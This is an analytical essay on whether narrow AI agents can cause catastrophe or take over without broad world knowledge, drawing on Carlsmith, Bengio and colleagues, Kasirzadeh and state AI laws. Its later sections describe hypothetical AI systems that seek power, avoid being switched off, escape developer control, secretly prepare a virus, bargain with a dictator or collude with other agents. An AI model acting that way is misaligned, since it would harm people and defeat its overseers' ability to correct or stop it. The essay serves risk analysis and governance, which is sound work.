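# Whether narrow AI agents can cause catastrophe without broad world knowledge

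## What narrow, agentic and broadly knowledgeable mean

Narrow AI does one task, or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess, recognising speech or placing orders on a stock exchange. Some narrow systems are also agents, which means they choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, with little human direction. Trading programs, driverless vehicles and certain weapons work this way. Most writing about AI catastrophe concerns the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which handle many unrelated tasks. Researchers disagree about how far narrow agents belong in the same discussion.

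One position is that a capable narrow agent can do large-scale harm. People already give such systems control of money, machinery and munitions, and a system that acts faster than anyone can stop it may do great damage without containing any information about what the damage means. The other position concerns the more specific danger of an AI system gaining and keeping power over humanity. People would resist with courts, armies, power switches and improvisation, so only a system with a general model of the world could stay ahead of them. The two positions are compatible, since someone can believe that a narrow agent might wreck a market, or do worse, but could never outmanoeuvre the people who come to shut it down.

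### Range, agency and skill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, the physicist Aguirre (2025) adds that a narrow system needs retraining before it can do anything new, while a general one performs tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for and learns others while in use. He also compares narrow AI to ordinary software. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it can only play chess.

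Generality comes in degrees, and people have less of it than they tend to think. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only compared with other humans, since it is not especially hard for a computer to play much better. Many animals also do things that humans cannot do well, such as navigating by echo. It makes more sense to ask how wide a range of tasks a system can do than whether it is general.

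*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to classifying systems by their range. It argues that calling a language model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a domain meaningless, while calling the same model general erases the distinction between narrow and general. The paper proposes classifying systems by who does the adapting, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. By this measure, most large language models are narrow. The objection is fair, but the proposed definition makes reliance on human help part of what "narrow" means. For the phrase "narrow agent" to mean anything, a system's independence has to vary separately from its narrowness. A rule that permitted only narrow systems in the paper's sense would also permit most of today's largest models.

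Agency here means behaviour that steers events toward a goal over many steps and around obstacles, with little human direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that moves reliably toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. The program shows agency whether or not it wants anything. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent, which vary in breadth. One, from a 1995 textbook, counts anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat, while another, from a 2024 paper, covers only systems that run on language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account has four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to bring about effects), goal complexity and generality. This suits the versatile assistants they mostly have in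 mind, but it makes narrow agents less agentic by definition, so anyone asking what narrow agents can do has to leave generality out.

Skill is how well a system performs at whatever it does. Aguirre calls it intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks, and distinguishes it from autonomy (independence of action) and generality (breadth of scope). He thinks the risks are most acute when all three are high. He uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence".

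Narrowness and generality are two ends of one scale, range. The other two properties are agency and skill. If each of the three is rated only as high or low, there are eight combinations, and examples of all eight are easy to find.

| System | Range | Agency | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude junk-mail filter | narrow | low | low |
| Robotic lawn mower | narrow | high | low |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | narrow | low | high |
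| Driverless car that outperforms every human driver (hypothetical) | narrow | high | high |
| Small language model | general | low | low |
| Personal assistant of limited ability that acts unsupervised | general | high | low |
| Large language model that only answers questions | general | low | high |
| Capable human professional | general | high | high |

In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that only humans combined all three properties. AI agents have since moved closer to combining them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, describes agents as increasingly capable and reliable but still prone to basic errors.

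The table shows that every combination can exist, but it is less certain that developers can raise one property without changing the others. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on any of the three tends to increase the rest, and in particular that a very general and skilled system may be easy to make autonomous. Grey and Segerie expect customer demand to keep making tools more agentic, because customers would often rather give a system an aim such as "increase customer satisfaction" than give a tool an instruction such as "send this email".

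### World models, small and broad

A world model is information inside an agent that predicts what follows from an action in a given environment. It is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s.

The word "world" is misleading, because the environment may be tiny. For a chess program, s is an arrangement of pieces plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, a is a legal move, and the rules determine the resulting position. The program can therefore have a complete model of its game, but it still cannot calculate how the game will end, because there are too many continuations to search. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, instead explores a tree of promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from the positions it reaches. The tree does not represent anything outside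 the game, such as the opponent's tiredness, the prize money or the computer's power supply.

Broad world knowledge is a world model that covers many domains, including people, institutions and how they respond. Its states include a regulator's suspicions and a supplier's stock, and its actions include lying and waiting. No agent has such a model in full. Aguirre lists a continually updated predictive model among the things people have, and he rated the general-purpose systems of mid-2024 as weak at real-world prediction. That rating is more than two years old and is little evidence about current models.

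Systems that can do many tasks usually also have broad knowledge, but the labels "narrow" and "general-purpose" are a poor guide to what a system has information about. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing ring-shaped peptides. Both classifications are defensible. AlphaFold contains information about molecules and none about governments, so a system can be labeled general-purpose and still lack broad world knowledge.

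A definition can also exclude narrow systems without any argument. The same report defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That is reasonable for a report about general-purpose AI, but the definition is not evidence that a narrow system could not escape control.

### Four hard cases

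An AI system can be narrow in what it knows, what its developers trained it to do, or what its operators allow it to do. These often coincide, as they do in a chess engine. It has information only about the board, its developers built it to win games, and it can only output moves. Within the game, it is also a highly skilled agent.

Sources differ on whether a program that plays several games is narrow. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes AlphaZero as narrow although it plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), because it reached its strength by playing more than five million games against itself and did not generalise from one game to the next. Aguirre gives AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, as an example of a general-purpose system. MuZero also plays Atari video games, and it learned the effects of its moves from play, without being given the rules.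 DeepMind still trained it separately for each game. The learning method is therefore general, but each trained program is narrow, since the copy that plays Go contains nothing about chess.

A self-driving car has one task, driving, and its operators let it do nothing else. Its agency is high, at least near the top of the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale, which starts at level 0 with a human doing all the driving. Aguirre observes that relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but that driving is so safety-critical that making it reliable enough takes extensive knowledge and understanding of the real world. A car needs to know, for example, that a child may follow a ball into the road, and that a police officer waving cars through a red light overrides the light. A system can therefore need broader knowledge to do the same task more reliably.

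It is unclear how much wider, because Aguirre makes the remark in passing and gives no measurement. Still, a model of how pedestrians behave near a kerb is very different from a model of banks or parliaments. The car is narrow in its training and its permissions, and fairly narrow in its knowledge. Someone who thinks that takeover requires breadth would expect even a car that drove better than every human to pose almost no danger of escaping human control, and the car's driving skill is not evidence against that view.

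The word predictor is a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text, not to act as an assistant. Because it is trained on a single task, some authors conclude that it must be narrow. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) classifies every existing AI system as narrow, from Go programs to large language models, and describes narrow systems as those designed for a specific task area. That description fits the paper's example, a chess program that cannot generate images, but it is a poor fit for a language model that writes computer code, summarises contracts and translates.

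Aguirre calls the label misleading in this case because predicting text well takes so many abilities that training produces a surprisingly general system. His argument is the stronger one. The next word may complete a chess game record, a drug dosage or an angry customer's reply, and a model needs information about each to predict them all well. Aguirre also argues that human raters reward models for doing many different things well, but this doesn't apply to a model that hasn't been trained on human ratings. The word predictor therefore has broad knowledge despite its narrow objective. It has little agency on its own because it produces a continuation and stops, but developers can add agency with a program that carries out the actions the text describes and feeds the results back to the model.

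A specialist agent made from a general model is the hardest of the four to classify. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, often to fit a model to one task. Suppose a company fine-tunes a large language model on market data and gives it a trading account and nothing else. Most people would call the resulting trading agent narrow AI. Aguirre expects developers with a fixed amount of computation to take a similar approach, using perhaps half of it to build a general model and the other half to reach very high skill in a narrower range of tasks. He describes the product as "super-human narrow capability backstopped by near-human general intelligence."

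The trading agent is narrow in its final round of training and in its permissions, but it is still a general-purpose system unless fine-tuning has destroyed its other abilities. The general model it was built from contained information about law, persuasion, computer networks and politics, and fine-tuning on trades does not guarantee that any of it is gone. Developers can try to remove specific knowledge, but so far a modest amount of further training has tended to bring it back. Permissions are even easier to change, because an operator can give the agent an email account in a minute.

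The claim that takeover requires broad world knowledge is about what a system knows. A regulator can check what developers trained the system to do, and what operators allow it to do, much more easily than what it knows. A chess engine lacks broad world knowledge however well it plays, but the fine-tuned trader may have it even if its job is modest.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second, by contrast, is a measure of speed. Aguirre put the large general-purpose models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimates that this much work would take around a billion years if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break.

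The compute used to train a model is only loosely related to its range and skill. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Aguirre's figure for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts AlphaFold at roughly 2 × 10²⁰. A model can thus become highly skilled at one task with relatively little compute. But Aguirre writes that the only known way to make AI both powerful and general is to run massive computations on neural networks.

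Some proposals for governing AI build on that difference. They would allow only narrow systems and tools, where a tool is a system that people keep under meaningful control. They would enforce this limit with a legal cap on training compute, because officials can count operations and audit a handful of chip companies far more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities. Aguirre, who makes one such proposal, acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. He counts competent narrow agents as tools if people can control them, but he does not treat narrowness as sufficient for safety. He suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation than its generality alone would call for, even if it is narrow and takes no actions itself.

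## How catastrophe differs from takeover

A catastrophe is defined by the amount of harm, whether a program, an army or a virus causes it. A takeover is a change in who holds power, and it could begin without any deaths. An expert virology system that only answers questions could help someone kill millions of people, yet it would hold no power over the survivors. A program could also cause an enormous number of deaths itself and then stop working without having taken power.

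### A scale of harm

Legislators have set the threshold for catastrophe much lower than academics have. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight;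 or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states started with a higher casualty figure. It was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and 100 or more in an earlier version of the New York law, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. No natural threshold separates catastrophic harm from lesser harm, so any figure is partly a choice about how much to regulate.

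Neither law would apply to a narrow system, however much damage it did. Both cover only models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Both also exclude falls in share value from property loss, so a crash set off by a trading program would not by itself meet the $1 billion test, even if shares lost a trillion dollars in value.

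Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use "catastrophe" for much larger events. They consider 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, as in a major earthquake, too small to be a global catastrophe, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage is enough. They deliberately set no exact threshold between those figures. They count the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion and both world wars among the many global catastrophes that have already happened. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets a similar threshold of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

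| Level | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in state law | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Too small to be a global catastrophe | 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
| Catastrophic risk | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | Chin |
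| Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life | Bostrom and Cirkovic |

The threshold for a global catastrophe is 10,000 times as high as the state laws' threshold in money and 200,000 times as high in lives. The claim that narrow AI "can cause catastrophe" can therefore be modest or extraordinary, depending on which threshold is meant.

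Permanent human disempowerment means that people survive but can never regain control of their future. On most views of what makes a life go well, it belongs in the last row. It has no figure in deaths or dollars because it is so bad due to its permanence. Takeover is one way it could happen. Extinction is in the same row, and it could happen without any AI system holding power afterwards.

### Delegated and acquired power

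Delegated power is control over money, machines or weapons that people have handed to a system. For example, the trading firm Knight Capital let a program trade on the stock market with the firm's money. Acquired power is control that a system gains beyond what people gave it. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, gains the use of computers whose owners never agreed to run it.

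A system needs no particular skill to receive delegated power. A crude program with access to a large account can lose a large sum, and the harm depends mostly on how much power people gave it. They can usually take that power back by freezing the account or cutting the connection, if they notice in time. If the system can stop them, it has acquired the power, even though people originally gave it.

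A system that has acquired power is still far from takeover, which requires keeping that power while people look for ways to remove the system. A worm may be running on a million computers, but it cannot adapt when their owners install a patch that its author did not foresee.

### Damage per minute and minutes to halt

A very simple model shows what determines the harm that a system does before people stop it. Let r be the damage per minute, and let T be the time to halt, meaning the number of minutes between the start of the harmful behaviour and the moment people or safeguards stop it. The harm is then

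H = r × T

Suppose that a malfunctioning program does $5 million of damage a minute, a figure invented for illustration. The total reaches $300 million after an hour, $1 billion after 3 hours and 20 minutes, and $1 trillion after about 139 days. It takes nearly four years to reach the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe. Nobody would knowingly leave such a program running that long, so steady damage at this rate would come nowhere near $10 trillion unless people were unable to stop it.

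Self-copying software is different because each copy can make more copies. Keep the same starting rate, but let it double smoothly every ten minutes. After t minutes the rate is 5 × 2^(t/10) million dollars a minute, and adding up the damage from the start to minute T gives

H = (50 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) million dollars

where 50 / ln 2 is about 72.

| | Steady rate | Rate doubling every ten minutes |
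|---|---|---|
| Damage after one hour | $300 million | $4.5 billion |
| Time to reach $1 billion | 3 hours 20 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Time to reach $1 trillion | 139 days | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Time to reach $10 trillion | 3.8 years | 2 hours 51 minutes |

A delay matters far more when the damage is growing. Ten extra minutes always add $50 million at the steady rate, but they roughly double the total once the doubling process has run for an hour or so. Growth like this can't continue for long, because a real worm would run out of vulnerable computers well before the total reached $10 trillion, when the damage rate would be almost $700 billion a minute.

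Judging by the model, a system without broad world knowledge could still do harm on the largest scale in three ways. The most obvious is to do damage very quickly. Doing $10 trillion of damage in an hour takes about $167 billion a minute, about 33,000 times the invented starting rate. A program could do that only if people had connected it to a large share of the world's money, infrastructure or weapons.

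Self-copying requires much less delegation, since the process can start on one machine. It needs many targets with the same weakness and a response slow enough for the copies to double several times first. Biological viruses also copy themselves, so a narrow system that helped someone design one could set off a growing harm without taking any action itself.

Harm can also be complete before anyone is able to act. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a program with authority to launch nuclear weapons would only have to be wrong once to cause a catastrophe. Being able to halt the program quickly would hardly help, because people would learn of the mistake after the launch.

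These routes depend on what people connected the system to, how many targets share a weakness, and whether anyone can reverse the system's actions. None requires the system to predict how people will respond. In each case, T depends on the people and safeguards around the system. A system capable of takeover would have to lengthen T through its own actions, such as hiding, making allies or disabling anyone who tried to switch it off. The argument that takeover needs broad knowledge is about that ability.

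### What the model leaves out

The formula counts only the damage that a system does directly while it is running. A slightly better version is

H = r × T + K − R

where K is the damage from knock-on failures and R is whatever people later recover.

The damage from a catastrophe can keep growing after someone has switched the system off. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex and tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even though each part appears to work as intended. Bostrom and Cirkovic also point out that, for many kinds of destructive event, much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order. For example, the harm from a week-long blackout goes beyond the direct effects of losing electricity.

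Some of the damage a narrow agent causes can be reversed or offset. Companies can restore files from backups, exchanges can sometimes cancel trades, and part of what a trading program loses is a gain for whoever traded with it. Deaths can't be reversed, but societies often recover even after many people die. The possibility of that recovery is the main difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one.

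The model also wrongly treats r and T as independent. People notice and respond to a loss of $5 million a minute much sooner than a loss of $50 a minute. A slow harm may continue for years because nobody thinks it is worth stopping.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a goal such as making paperclips, gathers resources, and removes the people who get in its way. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

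A superintelligence would spread damage from a single source with access to nearly every important system, and each gain in resources would help it make the next. Accumulative harm instead comes from many AI systems, each affecting only part of society, such as a market or a communications network. Their effects then reinforce one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

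Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, false content has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, automated trading has made markets unstable, and insecure household devices have become tools for attacking infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust hinders a common response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars. The scenario can end with no AI system in charge.

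Narrow systems fit the accumulative hypothesis well in principle, because damage can spread through the connections between markets, power grids and governments without any one system having a plan or a model of society. Kasirzadeh mostly discusses artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but she says her argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains. If she is right, narrow AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if no narrow system could take over.

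Her own scenario fits narrow systems less well. Trading programs, facial recognition and self-spreading malware can all be narrow. But the story also includes personalised propaganda that adapts to each reader and the automation of nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, both of which are much easier to imagine coming from a general-purpose model. Without these, there would be less distrust and economic distress when the blackout came. A version with only narrow systems is still possible, but more of the weakness would have to come from other causes.

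One objection is that societies correct gradual harms, because people have years to change the rules, repair the systems or stop using them. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that today's world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

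The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can spread quickly, but trade and daily life largely resumed, so it is poor evidence that the world cannot recover. Humanity also survived every disaster on Bostrom and Cirkovic's list, each of which killed more than 10 million people. That record is reassuring about familiar harms but is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

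Kasirzadeh's comparison to climate change is better, since each emission seems minor but the total does not. People have understood the problem for decades and still haven't stopped it, so having time to correct a harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Harms are easiest to correct when one firm or machine is visibly at fault, as with a malfunctioning trading program, and hardest when thousands of systems each do a little damage that their owners can ignore.

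Whether accumulative harm becomes existential depends on whether it grows faster than people repair it, and especially on whether it damages the institutions that repair it. Nobody has measured this for AI. Kasirzadeh proposes simulations to test the hypothesis and recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across banks. Such bodies could monitor narrow systems, which the California and New York laws do not attempt to do, as easily as general ones.

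## The argument that takeover requires broad world knowledge

A system that only does damage has to get past the safeguards that exist when it starts. A system that took power would also have to get past whatever people thought of next. The argument that takeover requires broad world knowledge rests on that difference:

1. To take over, an AI system has to gain power over humanity and keep it while people resist.
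2. The resistance would come from many domains, and it would change as people learned what the system was doing.
3. To overcome resistance like that, the system has to predict how people and institutions will respond, including in domains far from its own task.
4. So a system that takes over needs broad world knowledge.

The last step follows from the definition of broad world knowledge, so any disagreement must be about the premises. If the argument is sound, broad world knowledge is necessary for takeover, but it isn't sufficient, since most adults have it and none of them could take over the world alone.

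### What the premises claim

The premise about keeping power is mostly a matter of definition. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses "takeover" only for AI systems that actively seize power. He distinguishes this from other ways people could lose control, such as a group of people using AI to seize power from everyone else, or AI making the world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it.

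Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses nuclear contamination to explain why it matters whether an AI system resists being stopped. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does nothing to stop people from cleaning it up. Similarly, an AI system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but usually only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't oppose people who try to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it became existential. He may be too confident about the slow, accumulative harms that Kasirzadeh describes, but his argument is reasonable for a single malfunctioning system.

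Suppose a trading program began seizing accounts. Banks could freeze the accounts, judges could cancel the trades, engineers could disconnect the servers, and the police could arrest anyone who helped. Even if the program defeated the banks' software, that would not help it in court. People would also learn from each attempt. Bales adds that people would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with some AI systems against others.

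The premise about prediction is the easiest to doubt, because people have often been wrong about what a task requires. Chess once seemed to need something close to human reasoning, but it didn't. Carlsmith warns against claiming that an AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task, since such claims have a poor track record. Human rulers keep power by predicting people, but an AI system might keep it in another way.

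An AI could instead use overwhelming force, which can remove resistance without predicting it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that secretly prepares a highly contagious and lethal virus. Developing, testing and producing a vaccine would take months or years, even with help from friendly AI, and many people could die in the meantime. Such an attack requires a lot of knowledge about biology but much less about institutions. However, the paper also notes that an AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots were as dexterous and common as people. If it killed its opponents before then, it would also kill the people who ran its power stations, so it couldn't stay in control. This obstacle will shrink as people automate more of the economy.

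Another alternative to broad world knowledge is trial and error, with a great many failures. Influenza keeps infecting people despite vaccines, although the virus has no model of anything. It mutates at random, and the versions that get past people's defences spread. Software that copied itself with random changes might persist in the same way. But persisting is much less than holding power, and the method only works if attempts take few resources and failures don't matter. A failed takeover would matter because it would be very public.

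The premise is therefore slightly too strong. A system has to predict people and institutions unless it either has overwhelming force and doesn't need human labour, or can survive an enormous number of failures.

### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith restricts his analysis to AI systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capabilities:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy.
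- **Agentic planning:** the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, although he says he hasn't investigated them. A language model with all the relevant information would still lack strategic awareness if it didn't use that information to plan.

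These conditions define the systems that Carlsmith examines, and he doesn't claim to prove that no other system could take over. He includes planning and strategic awareness to explain why a system would seek power. Power helps with almost any goal, but a system can act on that fact only if its model of the world represents power in some way.

An AI needs far less knowledge to have a reason to seek power than to gain power. A trading program might represent the fact that it earns nothing while switched off, which would be a reason to avoid being switched off, but have no information about how its engineers would respond if it tried. Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and a successful takeover would need a high degree of it.

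A narrow system can also have a very ambitious goal. Bales compares a trading system designed to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, with one designed to give advice on a single trade within the next minute. He thinks AI systems would have much more reason to take control of civilisation if their goals were as open-ended as the first system's. But to act on that reason, the trading system would also need a model of the world that includes governments and what it could gain by controlling them. Without that, it would just keep trading.

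Carlsmith's list of tasks resembles an older one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom listed six abilities that would help an AI gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system could perhaps be superhuman at technology research with very little information about people, but social manipulation is about people by definition, and so is most strategy.

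Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to narrow agents. They argue that an AI system needs three things to pose a serious danger of escaping control: a wide enough range of actions, a drive toward goals, and intelligence, which includes knowledge. Because narrow training limits intelligence, they conclude that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, though they add that some risk remains.

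This conclusion rests on examples rather than experiments. The examples are programs that predict protein structures, play games such as chess, and detect cancer in medical images. The protein and cancer programs aren't agents in any interesting sense, so they would pose no risk of takeover even if takeover didn't require broad world knowledge. Chess programs are better evidence because they pursue a goal with great skill, yet nobody worries that they will escape.

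Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to build safer narrow systems. A general AI with no goals of its own would generate data for a single domain, and developers would train the narrow system on it. They say developers should choose a domain that doesn't give the system expert knowledge of areas such as persuasion and hacking, which could help it escape. The choice of domain matters because a narrow expert in hacking might get out of its developer's control without knowing anything about politics, even if it could not then take over.

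### When people supply the knowledge

An AI system may not need to predict people if a person does it instead. For example, a general with a large force of armed robots could decide which ministers to arrest, which broadcasters to seize and what to offer the judges. The robots would only need to move, recognise targets and follow orders. In an ordinary coup, the plotters need enough soldiers to go along with them, but obedient robots would make most of those soldiers unnecessary.

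*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. One danger is that military AI systems could carry out a coup. Another is that senior officials in an AI project or a government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its superhuman skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to build up power until they could stage a coup. The paper recommends that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single provider's AI controls them all.

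Some of these capabilities are much narrower than others. An AI that designs weapons could be narrow, and perhaps a hacking system could too. A superhuman strategist would need broad world knowledge, so part of the danger comes from general systems. But someone plotting a takeover who already understood the country's politics might need only the narrow systems.

The usual reply is that this would be a human seizure of power using AI. That is correct, and it is why Bales distinguishes human takeover from AI takeover. But most people would be just as powerless under a dictator with a robot army as under the robots themselves. The reply defends the argument about AI takeover but does not show that narrow systems are safe to distribute.

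The two kinds of seizure differ in ways that matter for prevention. One person can direct only a limited number of systems at once, and the orders and payments leave traces that others may find. The arrangement also depends on that person. If the dictator died, the robots might keep guarding the palace under their last orders, but they couldn't adapt when people found a way around those orders.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a rogue AI could offer a dictator technological or political advantages in exchange for advancing its goals. In a strict hierarchy, influencing the people at the top would be enough, since they can influence everyone below them. The AI would have less to predict because the dictator already knows how to deal with the army and the courts, so it would mostly need a good model of the dictator.

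A system that was superhuman at persuasion and nothing else would therefore be a serious problem for the argument.

But persuasion probably requires broad world knowledge. Convincing a dictator to invade a neighbour takes knowledge of armies, borders and money, and a persuader who got these wrong would soon lose the dictator's trust. Like predicting the next word of a text, persuasion is a single task, but doing it well requires information about almost everything.

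The premise about prediction still holds, but it applies to people and AI systems taken together. The combination needs broad world knowledge, which the AI system must supply if people don't.

### Several narrow systems together

The knowledge could also be spread across several AI systems, each with little of it. One might be skilled at hacking, another at finance and another at writing persuasive messages. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents with complementary skills, including narrow agents, could collude. If two systems can achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, colluding is rational, and nobody needs to program them to do it.

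Carlsmith gives a detailed example of how separate systems can together form a planner. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans. Another predicts how each plan would affect the company's earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call the plan legal and ethical. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller tasks for further systems. Only the combined system aims to maximise the company's earnings within the law. Carlsmith says that this combination has agentic planning and strategic awareness even though its parts do not.

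The example shows that no single part has to be an agent with strategic awareness. It is weaker evidence that every part can have narrow knowledge. To predict how any possible plan would affect earnings years from now, a system needs information about customers, competitors, regulators and wars, so it needs a broad world model even though it outputs only one number. The system that predicts the judges' verdict needs one too.

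A real test would use parts that each had information about only one domain. But many important effects pass between domains. A hacking system may predict that an attack will shut down a bank, and a legal system may predict how a court treats fraud, but neither predicts that the attack will lead the court to freeze the attackers' money. Ten domains make 45 pairs, and an effect could pass in either direction within each pair. Many of these links won't matter in practice, but there has to be some way to find the ones that do.

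Defenders of the argument reply that something must coordinate the narrow systems, and that the coordinator needs broad knowledge. In Carlsmith's example, the company's engineers do the coordinating when they decide which systems to build and how to connect them. He stresses that they deliberately design the combined system to plan. He also says that modular systems could come to act like an agent through complex interactions that nobody anticipated.

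Unplanned collusion between narrow systems is also difficult because, to agree to a conspiracy, a system has to represent the other system as a possible partner and people as an obstacle. A chess program can't do either. Bales says that whether AI systems with different skills would cooperate to seize power depends partly on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether people have anything to offer them as allies, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. A system narrow enough to be harmless alone usually can't do the reasoning needed to cooperate.

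Systems can learn to cooperate by trial and error, without any such reasoning. Two programs might settle into behaviour that benefits both because each keeps repeating what has worked. But they need many similar rounds to learn this, and people resisting a takeover would keep changing the situation. It is therefore much more plausible that narrow systems would learn to collude in a market this way than to defeat a government.

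A group of AI systems still needs broad world knowledge to take over, but no single member has to have all of it. The knowledge can be spread across the members and the way they work together. This makes the argument less useful to a regulator, because an inspector could examine each system separately, correctly find that it was narrow, and miss what the systems could do together.

### Hard problems and general reasoning

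A system may have to develop general reasoning to get good enough at a hard problem, so it might not stay narrow, as the objections so far have assumed it would. The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in a long written exchange in September 2021.

Ngo noted that AI had mastered chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein structure prediction, each time with a system far less general than people had expected. He thought this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

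Yudkowsky didn't think every hard problem required generality. He was willing to believe that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before any AI could end the world. He was much more worried about an AI that could design nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build. He thought it was no coincidence that the more dangerous problem was also the one that could change the balance of power.

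Yudkowsky reasoned that a program can learn chess from millions of practice games because the rules allow a computer to simulate the game perfectly. Nobody can simulate nanomachinery perfectly, so a system could not train on a trillion simulated attempts and would instead have to reason about situations unlike any it had met. He expected this kind of reasoning to work on other subjects too, including people.

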